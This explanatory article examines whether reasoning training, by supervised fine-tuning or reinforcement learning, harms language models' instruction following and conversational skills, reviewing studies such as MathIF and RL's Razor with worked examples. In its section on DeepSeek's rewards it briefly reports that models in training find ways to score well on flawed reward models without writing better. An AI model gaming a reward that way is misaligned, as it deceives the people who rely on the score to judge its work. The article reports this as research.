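# Does training language models for reasoning make them worse at conversation?

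## Reasoning training and the skills of conversation

Reasoning training teaches a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train the model on problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. Since 2024 this training has greatly improved models' performance on competition mathematics, code and science questions.

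Over the same period, users, researchers and some developers have complained that the resulting models are worse to talk to because they ignore parts of a request, write stiffly and handle people badly. Whether the complaints are right, and whether reasoning training is the cause, depends on what the training changes, which skill one measures and what counts as a loss.

### From base model to reasoning model

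Every chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large collection of documents. Given the question "A train covers 180 kilometres in 2 hours and 15 minutes. What is its average speed?", a base model may continue with the answer, 80 kilometres per hour, but it may just as well continue with another exam question, because exam questions often appear in lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) shows similar behaviour in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When someone asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer.

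Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a usable product. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A person, or nowadays more often a stronger model, writes out a solution, and the training raises the probability of each token of that solution given the tokens before it. Suppose the solution to a problem about a train's speed reads "2 hours 15 minutes is 2.25 hours, and 180 divided by 2.25 is 80". A model could also reach 80 by noticing that the train covers 20 kilometres every quarter of an hour, but SFT doesn't reward that route because it only rewards similarity to the supplied text. For the same reason, the model learns the text's length, layout and tone along with the mathematics.

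Developers make an instruct model by SFT on many kinds of request, usually followed by preference training, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers and the model learns to produce more answers like the preferred ones. It replies to the train problem with the speed and perhaps a line of working. A reasoning model has had further training on hard problems, and it writes a thinking trace first. It might convert the time, divide, and multiply back to check before answering the user. Some developers combine both behaviours in one model, with a thinking mode that turns the trace on or off.

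Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, document a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose every training stage is public. The same base model leads to a Think version, which writes a reasoning trace, and an Instruct version, which gives short, direct replies. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct version starts from the Think version as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, rather than directly from the base model, and then trains on about 2.2 million further examples with the traces removed. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) explains that this was done because it improved mathematics and code without making the replies longer. Comparing the "instruct" and "reasoning" members of such a family therefore means comparing two models that have both had some reasoning training.

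### How rewards become advantages

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model on its own answers instead of a supplied one. The model attempts the problem, something scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In Ouyang and colleagues' work, the score came from a reward model, a second network trained on human rankings to predict which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a variant that replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. For the train problem, the program extracts the final number and returns 1 if it is 80 and 0 otherwise. For code, it runs tests.

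A common way to turn these rewards into a change in the model is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The model answers the same problem several times, and the method scores each answer against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the train problem and gets two of them right.

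| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 80 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 72 (took 2 h 15 min as 2.5 hours) | 0 | −1 |
| D | 83.7 (took 2 h 15 min as 2.15 hours) | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, hence the round numbers. Training then raises the probability of every token in A and B and lowers that of every token in C and D. Had only one attempt succeeded, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and that of each failure about −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the problem contributes next to nothing to the training. The original method also has two brakes. It limits how far one update can move the probabilities, and it penalises KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved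 from those of a reference model. (Some developers drop that penalty, as the Olmo team did.)

This calculation ignores how an answer is written. If attempt A explains the conversion kindly and attempt B is a curt "80, obviously", both receive +1, so training reinforces B's rudeness as much as A's kindness. If the user had asked for the number in words, a checker that searches for the digits would fail the only answer written that way.

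The clearest real case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with RL directly from a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct answer and one for format, which depended only on whether the thinking trace was between the right tags. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. But it mixed English and Chinese in its traces and scored only 46.6% on a standard test of instruction following. Because R1-Zero never had the chat training that an instruct model gets, the low score shows how little instruction following a correctness reward teaches by itself, not that RL damaged the skill.

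DeepSeek explains that it did not simply reward good writing too because dependable reward models for tasks such as writing are hard to build, and a model in training tends to find ways to score well on a flawed one without writing any better. It therefore used preference-based rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's last RL stage. Programs can check some conversational demands, though, and *Tulu 3* already applied verifiable rewards to instructions of this kind.

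### The skills of conversation

"Conversation" covers several skills, and there is no reason to expect them to rise and fall together. It helps to separate five.

Instruction following means doing what a request asks, including its side conditions. The usual test is IFEval, which Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. Its 541 prompts cover 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as "use no commas" or a word limit. This makes scoring easy and repeatable but also narrow, because a reply can satisfy every such instruction and still miss the point of the request.

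Tone and naturalness concern whether a reply reads as if a considerate person wrote it. Researchers ask people or a language model to compare pairs of answers, but neither method is fully reliable. Ouyang and colleagues' paid raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Social understanding includes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel. In a typical test, a character in a short story moves an object while its owner is out of the room, and the test-taker has to say where the owner will look for it.

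Cooperation is the willingness to give something up for a shared gain, and researchers measure it with games from experimental economics. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game. Each player receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to put into a common pool, which the game multiplies by 1.6 and divides equally among the pool's members. If all seven share one pool and give everything, each ends up with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody gives. The full game adds a stage in which players can pay to reward or punish each other. Without that stage, a player gets back only about 0.23 of each token it gives, so one that thinks only of its own payoff gives nothing. The game's instructions set the players no goal, and it is debatable whether giving nothing is a failure of social skill or a correct reading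 of the rules.

Cultural sensitivity is knowing that customs and values differ between places, and answering accordingly. Tests use questions about everyday practices in particular countries, or compare the model's judgement of a social situation with that of people who live there.

### What "degrade" can mean

When a model scores worse on one of these tests after reasoning training, it may have lost an ability that no prompt will bring back, or the training may only have changed its default behaviour. A model that now answers a bereaved user with a numbered list may still write a warm letter of condolence when asked for one. Well before reasoning models existed, language models had abilities that they did not show by default. Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 could summarise code or work in other languages when prompted carefully, while their instruct model did so on a plain request.

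People also use the word when one skill stays the same while others improve. DeepSeek-R1's training stages show this kind of neglect. One round of reasoning-focused RL raised the model's AIME score from 59.0% to 74.0%, while its IFEval score barely changed, from 71.7% to 72.0%. Its score on ArenaHard, where a model judge compares answers to user requests, slipped from 77.0 to 73.2. Later stages, which added general data and preference rewards, raised IFEval to 83.3% and ArenaHard to 92.3. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has blamed similar neglect for GPT-5.2's weak writing.

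If reasoning training has removed a conversational ability, the model needs different training. If it has only changed the model's default behavior, a sentence in the prompt may be enough. If developers have neglected a skill, they need to work on it. Many published comparisons report a single score under a single prompt, which is not enough to tell a lost ability from a changed default.

### Forgetting and the alignment tax

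Researchers have written since the late 1980s about catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys a neural network's old skills. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) gives the standard explanation. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. When it trains on task A and then on task B, training on B changes weights that A relied on.

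*DeepSeekMath* shows that a model can forget one skill while training on another, and that mixing the training data can prevent this. Training a small model on code raised its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 12.2% to 25.0%. Training the same model on mathematics afterwards brought the score back down to 12.2%. A model trained on code and mathematics together in a single stage scored 29.3%, but it did somewhat worse on mathematics without tools than the model trained on code first and mathematics second. These experiments continued training a base model on hundreds of billions of tokens, far more than post-training normally involves, so they don't show how much forgetting to expect from reasoning training.

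Even a collapse that complete may not mean that the knowledge is gone. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that such drops often occur because the model no longer applies what it knows to the task. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about two sets of invented people, then trained it only on new people whose facts resembled those of one set. Recall of the dissimilar set collapsed, partly recovered although the model never saw those people again, and then slowly declined. The recovery can only have come from knowledge that had survived. When the new facts resembled both sets, recall of both declined without recovering. Knowledge can therefore be either hidden or erased, and testing a model only once cannot show which has happened.

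Post-training can improve or worsen a model's access to its knowledge. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared what six base models and their post-trained versions represent internally with what they answer. When asked whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the models mostly answered badly, even though their internal states separated the two kinds well, and post-training made the answers worse on average. When the models judged whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong. Judging texts is quite different from showing tact or warmth, but these results make it plausible that some conversational losses also come from failing to use an ability the model still has.

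The present dispute also has its origins in the "alignment tax", the loss of performance on other tasks that can come from training a model to be helpful. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used demonstrations and rankings from people to train GPT-3 to be helpful, producing InstructGPT. Raters preferred its answers to GPT-3's even when InstructGPT was a hundred times smaller. But the RL stage lowered performance on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing the RL updates with further updates on the original pretraining text reduced the losses on every test and took the model past GPT-3 on one of them, HellaSwag, though it still trailed on the reading tests and on translation. Increasing the penalty for drifting away from the starting model worked less well.

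In 2022 the worry was that training models to be helpful weakened their academic skills. The complaint about reasoning models is the reverse of this tax, that training for academic skill makes them less helpful. *Safety Tax* (2025) found a similar trade-off between reasoning and safety. Reasoning training weakened a model's safety behaviour, and later safety training restored it but somewhat reduced the model's reasoning ability. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) sensibly concludes from work on such taxes that researchers should measure both sides of the trade-off together and not assume that a loss is unavoidable.

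There are three main views of how reasoning training affects conversation. The first is that the training itself does harm, in part because a long thinking trace separates the user's instruction from the final answer. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of the evidence for this view. The second is that the training method matters more than the subject, because SFT on mathematics makes a model lose general skills, while RL on the same problems largely preserves them and changes the model less, as measured by KL divergence. This view rests largely on *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025). The third is that many of the reported losses are measurement errors, as when a scoring program checks for an exact closing phrase and fails a reply because the phrase is in bold.

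## The view that reasoning training harms conversation

Those who blame reasoning training itself make two arguments. The first is that rewarding correct final answers does nothing to preserve instruction-following. The second is that a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before its reply, leaving an instruction such as "use no commas" far back in the text and easy to overlook. The arguments are connected because longer traces tend to produce more correct answers, so rewarding correctness can also encourage length.

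Fu and colleagues introduced MathIF, their test of this view, in May 2025. In the version of their paper published in July 2026, they still claim that models which reason more effectively often struggle to follow instructions.

### How MathIF works

MathIF consists of 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school word problems to AIME questions. Each comes with one, two or three constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit, a forbidden word, a number of bullet points or a set closing phrase. There are two scores for a prompt with n constraints:

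hard accuracy = 1 if the reply meets all n constraints, otherwise 0

soft accuracy = number of constraints met ÷ n

Suppose a user poses the problem about the train's speed and asks for fewer than 500 words, no commas, and "Any other questions?" at the end. The model replies: "2 hours 15 minutes is 2.25 hours, and 180 divided by 2.25 is 80. Any other questions?" The answer is right, and the reply meets the word limit and ends as requested, but it has a comma after "hours". Its hard accuracy is 0 and its soft accuracy is 2/3. MathIF averages each score over all prompts and records separately whether the mathematics was correct.

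Fu and colleagues tested 23 models. The best, Qwen3-14B from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a hard accuracy of 50.71%, meaning it fully obeyed 213 of the 420 prompts. Its soft accuracy was 67.06%. Larger models did not always score higher. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 41.43%, below the 44.05% of the much smaller Qwen3-4B. These results are poor, but showing that reasoning training caused them would require testing the same model before and after that training.

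### Before and after reasoning training

Fu and colleagues made three such comparisons on two existing tests, IFEval and FollowBench. In FollowBench, a model judge (here GPT-4o-mini) checks whether replies satisfy increasingly detailed constraints.

| Instruct model | Reasoning model made from it | IFEval | FollowBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 90.38 → 78.74 | 61.82 → 49.26 |
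| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | s1-32B | 80.96 → 58.04 | 60.12 → 51.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | OlympicCoder-32B | 80.03 → 57.11 | 59.14 → 46.70 |

The drops on IFEval are far too large to be chance, and they are the best evidence that some reasoning training does harm. However, the developers trained all three reasoning models with SFT alone, so the table cannot show what RL does. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that did have RL, scored 82.8% on the same IFEval measure according to *VerIF* (2025). This is slightly above the 80.96% of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, though the two figures come from different runs. On Multi-IF, a test with several turns of conversation, QwQ-32B scored 64.2% on the first turn, below the 75.3% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the two were about level by the third turn.

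Fu and colleagues trained four base models to compare training methods directly. For SFT they used 18,000 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B, and for RL they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. In one variant they added a small reward of 0.1 for using the markers that separate the thinking trace from the answer. The table gives hard accuracy on MathIF.

| Base model | Before | SFT | SFT, then RL | RL alone | RL with format reward |
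| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.00 | 7.86 | 7.86 | 9.52 | 10.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.95 | 7.86 | 7.62 | 10.48 | 14.52 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 9.28 | 7.86 | 7.14 | 8.33 | 7.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 9.76 | 8.09 | 8.57 | 7.85 | 7.86 |

Without the format reward, obedience fell in all twelve cases, but most of the falls were tiny. With scores this low on 420 prompts, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and only Qwen2.5-7B fell by more than twice that. SFT halved its score and RL alone cut it by a third, while its average on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 13.59% to 23.10% with SFT and 28.39% with RL. The consistent direction is some evidence of a real effect, but the other three models scored so low before this training that their scores could hardly fall. Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, all four models started without chat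 training, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reasoning training damages a skill already learned.

The format reward is relevant to the argument from narrow rewards. It brought Qwen2.5-7B back to 14.52%, close to where it started, but the mathematics average dropped to 24.80%. The four-point recovery over plain RL is a little under two standard errors, so it is suggestive at best.

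### A fall within the margin of error

DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview looks like a clear case of RL improving a model's mathematics while making it worse at following instructions. Luo, Tan and colleagues made it by applying RL to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, an SFT model, using about 40,000 mathematics problems. On MathIF's problems without constraints, it solves 58.10%, compared with 52.86% for its predecessor. With constraints, it follows all of them on 14.52% of prompts, compared with 17.14%.

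In whole numbers, that is 61 obeyed prompts against 72. Treating the two results as independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.145 × 0.855 ÷ 420 + 0.171 × 0.829 ÷ 420) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

The gap is 2.6 points. Two equally obedient models would differ by at least that much about three times in ten, so this comparison can't establish that RL made the model less obedient. (It can't rule out a small loss either. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more sensitive.)

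Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, gave DeepScaleR more RL, adding an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to every problem. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.0003 for each token by which the output missed the requested length, so a correct answer that ran 1,000 tokens over earned 0.7. A second version learned to treat the number as an upper limit.

Each version obeys 83 MathIF prompts, a score of 19.76%. That is 5.2 points above DeepScaleR, or about two standard errors, so the gain is probably real. Both versions also solve more of the problems with constraints (42.86% and 45.71%, compared with DeepScaleR's 36.19%), but slightly fewer of those without.

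The L1 models followed instructions better after further RL on mathematics in which the reward also depended on following an instruction. This supports the complaint about narrow rewards but is evidence against any general claim that RL on mathematics makes models worse at following instructions. The reason for the improvement is unclear because the L1 models also learned to write shorter traces.

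### Does a longer trace weaken instructions?

Fu and colleagues tested in several ways whether distance weakens an instruction. They first sorted three models' replies by the length of the thinking trace and found that the models followed instructions less as traces grew longer. This is weak evidence, because hard problems produce long traces and models also follow instructions less on hard problems. Qwen3-32B fully followed the instructions in 73.33% of the prompts built on primary-school problems and only 18.33% of those built on AIME questions. The researchers also capped outputs at 16,384 tokens, and a model that runs out of space can't finish with the required phrase.

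They then lengthened the trace while keeping the problems the same. Each time DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its reasoning, they added the word "Wait" to make it continue. Soft accuracy fell steadily as the number of extensions rose from two to eight. Because the problems were the same, their difficulty can't explain the drop. But the experiment covered only one small model on the 90 easiest problems, and forcing a model to continue after it has finished may lower its accuracy for reasons unrelated to distance.

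Another experiment gave the same model further RL with different limits on the length of its responses. Overlong answers earned nothing.

| Limit during RL | Hard accuracy | Mathematics average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before this RL | 17.14 | 36.13 |
| 1,000 tokens | 19.05 | 28.73 |
| 2,000 tokens | 16.43 | 36.32 |
| 4,000 tokens | 16.91 | 40.03 |
| 8,000 tokens | 14.29 | 39.82 |

The shortest limit clearly hurt performance in mathematics. The trend in obedience is less certain, since even the shortest and longest limits differ by only about 1.9 standard errors. If the trend is real, it suggests that the length RL encourages matters more than RL itself, because the model with the shortest limit was at least as obedient after training as before.

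The most convincing result came from repeating the constraints at the end of the reasoning trace, just before the answer. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.81% to 59.29%, well beyond sampling error. The model could evidently satisfy many constraints it had been missing, so at least part of its poor score reflects a failure to apply the instruction rather than a lost ability. But the reminder also reduced the share of correct answers, from 70.00% to 63.81% for Qwen3-32B and from 51.90% to 30.00% for a smaller model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, whose soft accuracy hardly improved.

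These tests don't show how much a reasoning trace hurts performance in ordinary use. Senthil Kumar (2026) found in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* that switching thinking on in Qwen3 models lowered IFEval scores by only 0.55 to 3.52 points.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Fu and colleagues go further and suggest that reasoning and obedience inherently compete. Adding constraints lowered the number of correct answers for 21 of the 23 models. In the four models they examined closely, replies that were both correct and obedient were rarer than replies that were only one or the other.

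The second pattern can be explained without competition, because any model that is weak at two things will seldom do both at once. Qwen3-0.6B solved 32% of the constrained problems and fully obeyed 28% of the prompts. If the two were unrelated, we would expect 9% of its replies to be both correct and obedient, 23% to be only correct, and 19% to be only obedient.

Across all 23 models, those that solved more problems usually followed instructions better too, with a correlation of about 0.77 between unconstrained correctness and hard accuracy. Because the models differ in size and in their other training, this doesn't refute the claim that reasoning training harms a given model, but it does make it hard to say that better reasoning generally comes with worse instruction-following.

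*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports the same symptom. When models that reason step by step fail mathematics tasks, they have often found the right solution but broken a requirement for the output, while models that answer directly more often get the reasoning wrong. But if a model makes fewer mathematical mistakes, broken output requirements will account for a larger share of its failures even if it follows instructions just as well.

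*From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) calls the trade-off inherent and offers more direct evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to follow instructions inside its thinking trace, using separately trained weights for the final answer. The share of MathIF constraints that its answers met rose from 73.0% to 82.6%, but its mathematical accuracy fell from 45.0% to 28.0%. When they selected a version based only on how well its final answers followed instructions, accuracy did not fall (it was 45.6%), but instruction-following did not improve. The loss of accuracy seems to come from controlling how the model thinks, which is unnecessary when a user only wants to constrain the reply, for example by asking for no commas.

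Other results suggest that the two skills can coexist. *RAIN-Merging* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared how reasoning training and instruction training had changed the weights of the same base model. The main directions of change hardly overlapped, with a similarity below 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical. Adding an adjusted version of the instruction changes to the reasoning model made it follow instructions better, and it reasoned about as well as before. *Beyond the Trade-off* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) achieved a similar result with reinforcement learning. Since researchers can largely remove the conflict after training, it is a real defect of the original training method but hardly inevitable in reasoning models.

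### Newer models and ordinary requests

MathIF's 23 models are all from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published scores for the leading models of 2026. Similar tests show improvement. *ReasonIF* (Kwon, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open reasoning models on 300 mathematics, science and common-sense questions, each with one formatting instruction. Final answers complied 57.3% of the time on average, and the best model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507, reached 78.7%. The fairest comparison is the top score on MathIF's single-constraint prompts, 63.57%, though the questions and constraints differ. When *ReasonIF* applied the instructions to the thinking trace instead, no model complied more than 25% of the time.

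*The Instruction Gap* (2026) counted 1,061 broken instructions for DeepSeek-R1 and 812 for OpenAI's o4-mini, but far fewer for the newer GPT-5, which also reasons before answering. On Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a leaderboard for a test with 58 kinds of checkable constraint, Grok 4.3 leads with 83.3%, followed by the reasoning version of Grok 4.20 with 82.9%. Reasoning models can therefore follow formatting instructions well. These scores cannot show whether the same models would have done better without reasoning training, or how much their developers had to do to offset its effects.

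High scores may also reflect training on the kind of instruction the test uses. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), who created IFBench, found in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* that most models overfit to a small set of constraints and have trouble with unfamiliar ones. They acknowledge that checkable constraints can seem contrived and that many real user requests are hard to check automatically.

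MathIF has the same limitation. It tests whether a model can wrap an answer in quotation marks, not whether it can explain a mistake without condescension. If narrow rewards are the problem, the harm could well extend to manners. The argument that a long trace puts too much distance between an instruction and the answer applies less readily to manners, because people rarely ask a model to be considerate.

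## The view that the training method does the harm

Supporters of the second view agree that many reasoning models have got worse at other things, but they blame SFT rather than mathematics. If they are right, a model that learns mathematics by SFT should become much worse at following instructions, while a copy that learns the same mathematics by RL should not. Huan and colleagues ran this comparison in July 2025, prompted by an audit of released models.

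### An audit of released models

The audit covered more than 20 open reasoning models and twelve benchmarks. Four benchmarks test mathematics, and four test other reasoning such as programming and graduate-level science. The remaining four, which the researchers call non-reasoning tasks, come closest to conversation. They are IFEval, CoQA (questions about a passage, asked as a dialogue), MC-TACO (common sense about time, such as how long an event usually lasts) and HaluEval (telling facts from made-up claims).

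To put different models on one scale, Huan and colleagues introduced the Transferability Index:

relative gain on a benchmark = (new score − old score) ÷ old score

Transferability Index = mean relative gain on a group of other benchmarks ÷ mean relative gain on the mathematics benchmarks × 100

A model that improves by 50% on mathematics and loses 10% on the non-reasoning tasks has an index of −20 for those tasks.

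All nine SFT models that the researchers list have a negative index for non-reasoning tasks, from −3.1 to −166.3, while five of the six RL models have a positive one. But the two groups had different starting points. All six RL models started from base models, whereas seven of the nine SFT models started from instruct models, which had much more ability to lose. On IFEval, the SFT that produced OpenThinker2-7B lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 80.0% to 47.7%, while the RL that produced SimpleRL-7B raised the corresponding base model's score from 47.4% to 48.4%. A user would find the two resulting models about equally good at following instructions.

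The index can also mislead, because a small change has a large effect when the old score is near zero. The highest non-reasoning index in the audit, 104.5, belongs to a 1.5-billion-parameter RL model, even though its IFEval score fell from 30.7% to 28.9%. Most of that index comes from the model's CoQA score, which rose by one percentage point, from 0.3% to 1.3%, a relative gain of 333%.

DAPO-Qwen-32B is the exception among the RL models. Its index of −6.8 is mild, but its IFEval score fell from 83.8% to 59.8% after RL alone. If both figures are right, RL can do nearly as much damage as SFT. But 83.8% is suspiciously high for a base model, since the instruct version scored only 79.1% in the same audit.

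### The same mathematics, taught two ways

In their controlled experiment, Huan and colleagues removed the difference in starting points by training Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems in three ways. They trained two models with SFT on solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode on for the first model and off for the second. In both cases they kept only solutions that reached the right answer. They trained the third model with 140 steps of GRPO, using a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty.

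| Test | Before | SFT, thinking on | SFT, thinking off | RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.0 | 55.7 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Both SFT models lost more than 26 points on IFEval, far more than chance could explain. The RL model improved slightly more at mathematics than either of them and kept its IFEval score.

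Huan and colleagues go further and argue that learning mathematics by RL improves non-reasoning skills. They cite an index of +29.3, which is the RL model's mean relative gain on non-reasoning tasks (51.6%) as a percentage of its mean relative gain on mathematics benchmarks (175.9%). The gains on the four mathematics benchmarks are 328%, 309%, 45% and 21%. The gains on the non-reasoning tasks are 182% for CoQA, 14.0% for HaluEval, 9.3% for MC-TACO and 1.2% for IFEval. CoQA supplies almost 90% of the non-reasoning gain, and without it the index would be about 5.

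It is also unclear whether the rise on CoQA means better dialogue. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a capable chat model, scored only 9.4% on it, so the score probably depends heavily on whether a model replies in the few words the test expects. The experiment is good evidence that RL preserved the skills it measured, but weak evidence that RL improved them. The measured damage from SFT remains large without CoQA, with the first SFT model's index moving only from −41.2 to about −37.

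The paper gives the RL model an average of 60.0 on other reasoning tasks, but the model's four scores (57.7, 40.6, 65.4 and 40.2) average 51.0. The first SFT model averaged 45.3, so the RL model leads by less than 6 points, rather than nearly 15.

A more serious doubt concerns the scoring of models that think. Huan and colleagues also tested Alibaba's own Qwen3-14B, which has a thinking mode. It scored 90.5% on IFEval with thinking off and 42.9% with thinking on, and its HaluEval score fell from 70.7% to 5.5%. The weights are identical in both modes, so forgetting can't explain the drop. The lower scores are also close to those of the first SFT model. Senthil Kumar found a far smaller drop when thinking was switched on in Qwen3 models. Perhaps the scoring program treated the thinking trace as part of the reply, or the model ran out of space before replying. Either problem would also have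 lowered the first SFT model's scores.

This can't easily explain the second SFT model, which learned from solutions without thinking traces and still fell to 41.4% on IFEval. At least one published reply also shows a real failure. An SFT model was asked to repeat a request word for word and then write a resignation email with its title in double angle brackets. It produced more than 3,000 repetitive tokens about how to begin and never got to the email. The RL model repeated the request and wrote a courteous email, but left out the brackets.

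The RL model also stayed closer to the base model. Its KL divergence from the base model was 0.019 on IFEval prompts and 0.084 on mathematics problems, compared with 0.283 and 0.372 for the second SFT model. These numbers may help to reconcile the experiment with the results of Fu and colleagues, whose RL made Qwen2.5-7B worse at following instructions attached to mathematics problems. RL on mathematics changes what a model writes about mathematics more than what it writes elsewhere, so damage is most likely to appear on the mathematics problems in MathIF and less likely to appear in IFEval, which mostly covers other subjects.

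### Why RL stays close to the original model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, published that September, offer an explanation. Their name for it refers to the claim that, of all the ways to solve a new task, RL prefers those closest to the original model. They start from what each method minimises:

SFT loss = − average of log π(y|x), over answers y that a teacher wrote

RL loss = − average of A(x, y) × log π(y|x), over answers y that the model itself just wrote

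Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and A is the advantage. The formulas differ in two ways. In RL, the model trains on answers it currently produces (on-policy training), and it also learns from wrong answers through their negative advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also treats the source of the samples as the key difference.

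Suppose a base model has three ways of answering the question about the train's speed. With probability 0.6 it divides 180 kilometres by 2.25 hours, and with probability 0.2 it counts 20 kilometres per quarter of an hour. Both methods give the right answer. With probability 0.2 it wrongly takes the time as 2.5 hours. Training could make the model perfectly accurate by reweighting the right answers, which multiplies the probabilities of both correct methods by the same factor, or by having it imitate a teacher who always counts quarter-hours.

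| | Divides by 2.25 | Counts quarter-hours | Wrong | KL(new ‖ base) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Reweighted | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Imitates the teacher | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.61 |

The last column is the sum, over the answers, of the new probability times the natural logarithm of new probability ÷ old probability. For the reweighted model that is 0.75 × ln(0.75 ÷ 0.60) + 0.25 × ln(0.25 ÷ 0.20), or 0.22. For the imitator it is ln(1 ÷ 0.20), or 1.61. Both models now answer perfectly, but the imitator has moved about seven times as far. If the teacher had preferred the first route, the imitator would have moved only 0.51, so the distance depends on how unusual the teacher's answers are for the student.

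The divergence in the other direction, KL(base ‖ new), weights by the base model's probabilities. It is infinite for both new models because each has dropped at least one answer that the base model sometimes gave. If they kept a probability of 0.01 for each dropped answer, the divergence would be 0.43 for the reweighted model and 2.74 for the imitator, so the imitator would still diverge more.

RL tends towards the reweighted model because it trains on answers the model itself generates. The base model produces the first route three times as often as the second, and training reinforces both in roughly that proportion. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RL with a right-or-wrong reward ends at, of all the perfectly accurate models, the one with the smallest KL(new ‖ base). Real neural networks don't generally meet these conditions, so the theorem describes a tendency.

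The same reasoning suggests why correct demonstrations can still do harm. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) analyses a simple mathematical model in which every demonstration is correct but also has the teacher's style. Fitting that style can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers on earlier tasks. The model produces only one token at a time and is much simpler than a chatbot, but the student in the train example also picks up a preference that it didn't need in order to answer correctly.

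### The KL law and its test

To test the idea on language models, Shenfeld and colleagues used RL and SFT to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, then tested it on six other benchmarks, including IFEval. Because the amount of forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. With RL, accuracy on the new task rose while the other scores barely changed. With SFT, the other scores fell as accuracy on the new task rose, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a sharp loss. SFT on the chemistry questions produced the same trade-off in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

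The researchers then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting under either method. The best was the KL divergence between the base and new models, KL(base ‖ new), measured only on prompts from the new task. To test this under close control, they took a small network that had learned to recognise clothing and trained it to tell odd digits from even ones. Any odd digit was a correct answer for an odd digit, and any even digit for an even one, so there were many equally good solutions. A curve based on KL(base ‖ new) predicted how much the network forgot about clothing with an R² of 0.96. KL(new ‖ base) did nearly as well, at 0.93, but no measure of change in the weights exceeded 0.58. For the language models, the R² of the KL(base ‖ new) curve was 0.71.

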